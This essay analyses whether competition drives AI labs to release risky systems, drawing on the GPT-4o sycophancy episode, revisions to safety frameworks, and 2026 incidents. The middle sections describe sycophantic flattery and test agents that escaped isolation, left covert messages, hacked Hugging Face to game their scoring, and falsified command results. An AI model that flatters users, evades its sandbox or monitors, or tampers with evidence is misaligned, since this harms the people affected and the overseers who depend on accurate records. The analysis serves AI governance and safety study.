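On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed the problem by April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

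OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to training. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy.

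The update generally did well in automated tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company went with the good measurements over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

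The user trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like flattery. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and users approve of 90% of the sycophantic updates but only 60% of the others. Passing the trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 14%.

OpenAI also had stronger defences against misuse than against unintended behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them mainly to track progress.

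This case fits Carlsmith's account of an honest mistake. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The testers' unease was too vague to make the launch reckless, though one could call OpenAI negligent for discussing a risk without testing for it.

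The case is much weaker evidence about competition. In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision to users' positive response and does not mention rivals. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, which suggests some hurry, but companies can also update a product often because updates cost little.

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI corrected the model's flattery within days. It could do so because millions of people saw the flattery at once and the old version was still available. The agent in the blackout, by contrast, gave nobody a reason to complain for eight months. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when the measurements looked good, a policy that would have stopped the launch of the flattering model.

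### What companies promise if their rivals go ahead

A few days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for models whose abilities could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

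One clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would make the world more dangerous and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It would first have to judge that lowering its requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

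OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortened the first part to "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The full clause is more demanding. The employee in Karnofsky's story wants to go ahead because a less cautious company probably will, whereas OpenAI would need proof that such a company already had. Two companies that both followed the clause could not push each other's safeguards lower, because each would have to stay more protective than the other.

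A third company with poor safeguards could still lead both of them to weaken theirs. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 81% and still be more protective than the rival. Nineteen dangerous requests in a hundred would then succeed instead of one. That would greatly increase the risk unless the people making those requests would otherwise have gone to the rival, and OpenAI itself would judge whether they would have.

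In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a broader promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it could keep the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

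The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

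Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all its competitors with such models could make that argument, it would wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. In the first situation, Anthropic resembles the well-placed leader in the race models, whose position allows it to be careful. The second promise addresses an assurance problem. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the grid company's situation. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from July 2026, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

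Besides competition, Anthropic's (2026) announcement cited a political climate hostile to regulation and future precautions that might be impossible for one company to take alone. The company had also found its danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. A developer in a fast race may therefore always have better evidence about its previous model than about its current one.

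Anthropic's response to these doubts partly supports the sceptics. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed that it had and added the safeguards. It says this was feasible at reasonable cost, and it kept those protections in the new policy. Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected later precautions to cost far more. It also wrote that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The policy is good evidence that competition changes what a careful developer is willing to do, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has released a system it would otherwise have held back.

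Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because it makes a release with unacceptable risks more likely. They changed their minds partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also note that under the old rule, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has acknowledged that its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause.

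Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It could therefore report that the overall danger was unacceptable and release a model anyway. The company would then struggle to claim that it had not noticed the risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness, the argument would be about whether its rivals' behaviour justified taking that risk.

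### Harm from systems that nobody released

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed".

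OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability in order to decide what safeguards its models would need. It gave them 898 hacking problems, including 198 that its models had never solved. It ran the agents in separate environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, with weaker safeguards than it uses with the public. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and began looking for answers elsewhere. Of the problems they discussed during the incident, 93% were among the 198.

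Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, but from what they had read about the test online, they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

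The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some of them noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised. OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This was misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agents pursued a good score in a way that some of them recognised their developer had probably not intended.

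OpenAI had warning of the danger in late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff repaired it. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board and erased it only as a side effect of the repair. As with the grid company's engineer and manager, different people knew different parts of the problem. After testing resumed, the agents had built a new board by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

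At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. OpenAI's agents had got past controls meant to isolate them, whereas Anthropic had left its models connected to the internet by mistake. Much of the blame for Anthropic's incidents therefore lies with human error, although the attacks still hit organisations that nobody had meant to target.

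The harm occurred without either company having to decide whether to release these systems, so an argument about release decisions alone is too narrow. Carlsmith worried less about "unintentional deployment" than about deliberate release, partly because developers have more control during testing. They have less of that control when they turn safeguards down to find out what a model can do. The release licence that Guest and colleagues suggest would not have covered OpenAI's research model.

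Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had also called for safeguards against misalignment when the company used models with High hacking ability internally on a large scale. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the protections it applies to public use would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have noticed the attack much sooner but had not applied those protections to these tests. Neither company blames competition for this in its account. Competition could still make such incidents more common by giving companies a reason to run more tests at once or restart them quickly after a fault.

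### Pauses and withheld releases

Both companies held back some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI paused some training in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its pauses in a post at the end of August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then stopped a much wider range of work. The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October.

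| What had gone wrong | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| An OpenAI agent evaded an internet filter | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
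| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | Its public release | No end date announced |

OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests found, even though it still had strong rivals. This is the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics, because it shows that competition does not always force companies to release what they have built.

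But Carlsmith's argument holds even if competition doesn't force every release. Even with a rival close behind, the grid company would wait if an incident raised its estimate of the risk from 5.5% to 10%. On either view, then, we would expect a company to stop after a frightening failure. The views differ on what it would do when it has moderate doubts but nothing has visibly gone wrong, as when testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.

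Most of the pauses don't help with that question, because they followed attacks on real computers or an agent that had escaped its controls. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception because it had not harmed the public. But OpenAI shelved it within days of pausing other work over its agents' behaviour, when everyone at the company had reason to take a bad test result seriously. This one decision doesn't show whether the same result would have stopped a release a year earlier.

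How much a developer loses by waiting also matters. It loses little by stopping for two weeks if its rivals are months behind or have stopped too. It loses more by shelving a model, although having a successor nearly ready reduces the loss. By December 2026 AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had continued the series.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. On September 1, OpenAI said the model was its first with Critical hacking ability, and two days later it began giving selected customers access. It limited the full hacking ability to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A sceptic could call this restraint, since OpenAI kept back the most dangerous part of a valuable product, but a critic could answer that OpenAI went ahead with a model at the level where it had promised, in its 2025 framework, to halt until it had specified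 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to revise the rules before any of its models reached the Critical level, so the release didn't necessarily break a promise. Limits on access work much better against malicious users than against the model's own unintended behaviour, because an agent can search someone else's servers for answers even when its user would never attack anyone.

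### Whether warning shots stop developers

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has argued that early failures would alert developers and make them stop before a catastrophe. Carlsmith also expects some warnings, but replies that developers may fix only the problems they can see, and that a system can behave better afterwards while the underlying fault remains.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit Garfinkel's view fairly well. Although nobody died, OpenAI delayed its most important training, isolated the research model and promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. It also promised to slow the growth of its models' abilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. Companies that had ignored the Future of Life Institute's appeal in 2023, when there was little evidence of danger, took expensive steps once there was more.

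A warning helps only if somebody recognises it. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in May, but the company did not stop until July. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents was in April, and the company disclosed them all at the end of July. These failures were fairly conspicuous, because intruders leave traces and victims look for them. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents.

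The repair in early July is a small example of what worries Carlsmith. OpenAI's security staff closed one route the agents had used, removed leaked passwords and rebuilt the service. But the agents still had the same tendencies and the same unsolvable problems, and they soon found other routes. This could happen without the agents hiding anything, because the people who made the repair didn't know what had caused the crash.

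After the attack, OpenAI looked much harder for the causes. It found that one of the training runs that produced the research model had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which became more common over the run. Unauthorised communication had also increased, probably because OpenAI trains some agents to work together and the habit had spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. OpenAI also blamed the agents' refusal to give up on hopeless problems and their readiness to adopt goals from one another. Because these findings explain why the agents behaved as they did, a fix based on them is more likely to last.

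After the incident, METR called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, The Decoder reported. These would also assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the root causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, longer than some of the pauses lasted.

Checking will be difficult because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what the misbehaviour looked like. A monitor that engineers adjust to recognise July's misbehaviour should be good at finding it again, but may miss a new version. If OpenAI also used the monitor's alarms to decide what to penalise in training, a fall in alarms would be as ambiguous as the chart that Karnofsky's two employees argue about. The company could partly resolve this by keeping a second monitor out of training and checking whether it also detects less misbehaviour.

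The agents' records give Carlsmith limited support. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood investigators examined, agents deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command while experimenting with ways to make cheating look legitimate. The examples were easy to notice, and the investigators saw no sign that any agent had altered the master copy of its records. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But they tried tampering with evidence without anyone suggesting it, and people use that kind of evidence to decide whether a repair has worked.

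On this record, warning shots can make developers pause for a while. For Garfinkel to be right about catastrophe, developers must also notice the warnings in time, find the real causes and remain paused until they have dealt with them. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls again in September, after it had announced new safeguards and restarted its largest training run. This is a reason to doubt that the first repairs were enough, though the second incident was much less serious, as one would also expect if the repairs had partly worked.

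### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI explained why it launched the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic explained why it changed its policy. OpenAI's account doesn't mention fear of a rival, but that is weak evidence that such fear played no part, because a company that released something early for that reason would have little incentive to say so.

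The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more independent. OpenAI did not pay for it, and the investigators read the agents' raw reasoning. But Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They were also not asked to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

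Large companies in general write very little about these dangers. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment and 85% the risk of discrimination. The sample excludes several leading developers because their shares aren't publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic may be unusually open, in which case companies that publish less could be making quite different decisions.

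The known cases are also a skewed sample. Outsiders hear about a faulty release when it causes trouble, and about a withheld one when the company announces it or somebody tells a journalist. They seldom hear about models that a company quietly abandoned, so companies look less careful than they are. But they also seldom hear about dangerous models that a company released and that have caused no harm so far, which has the opposite effect. A handful of cases from two companies is too few to tell which effect is larger.

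None of the failures came close to a catastrophe, either, so they are only limited evidence about Carlsmith's argument. A company that risks releasing an embarrassing chatbot might never take a similar risk with a system that could kill millions. Or it might be less careful with the more dangerous system, if that system were also worth far more to the company and its rivals.

### Calls to slow down together

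In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops more powerful systems, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, also called for a coordinated slowdown.

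Amodei's distinction between the two steps is consistent with his company's policy. A company can gain some trust by letting evaluators in, whatever its rivals do, but if it slows down alone, it may only lose its lead. Evaluators inside every leading company could make slowing down easier, because each company would have better reason to believe that the others had also slowed down. They would also make the public less dependent on what companies choose to report about themselves.

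These statements are evidence that people who run AI companies feel pressure from their rivals, but the people making them are not impartial. A leading company benefits if the companies behind it slow down too, and saying that nobody can stop alone is a convenient excuse for not stopping. But Amodei and Altman were asking for limits that would bind their own companies, and OpenAI had already paused work and was about to shelve a model without waiting for an agreement.

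Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days after Amodei's essay that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If companies reliably do this by themselves, the sceptics are right and coordination would add little. But one delay shows only that Meta was willing to wait that time. Zuckerberg also has an interest in the answer, since a company trying to catch up has more to lose from an agreed limit on speed.

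On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it eases the assurance problem only if the auditors' findings convince each company that its rivals are complying.
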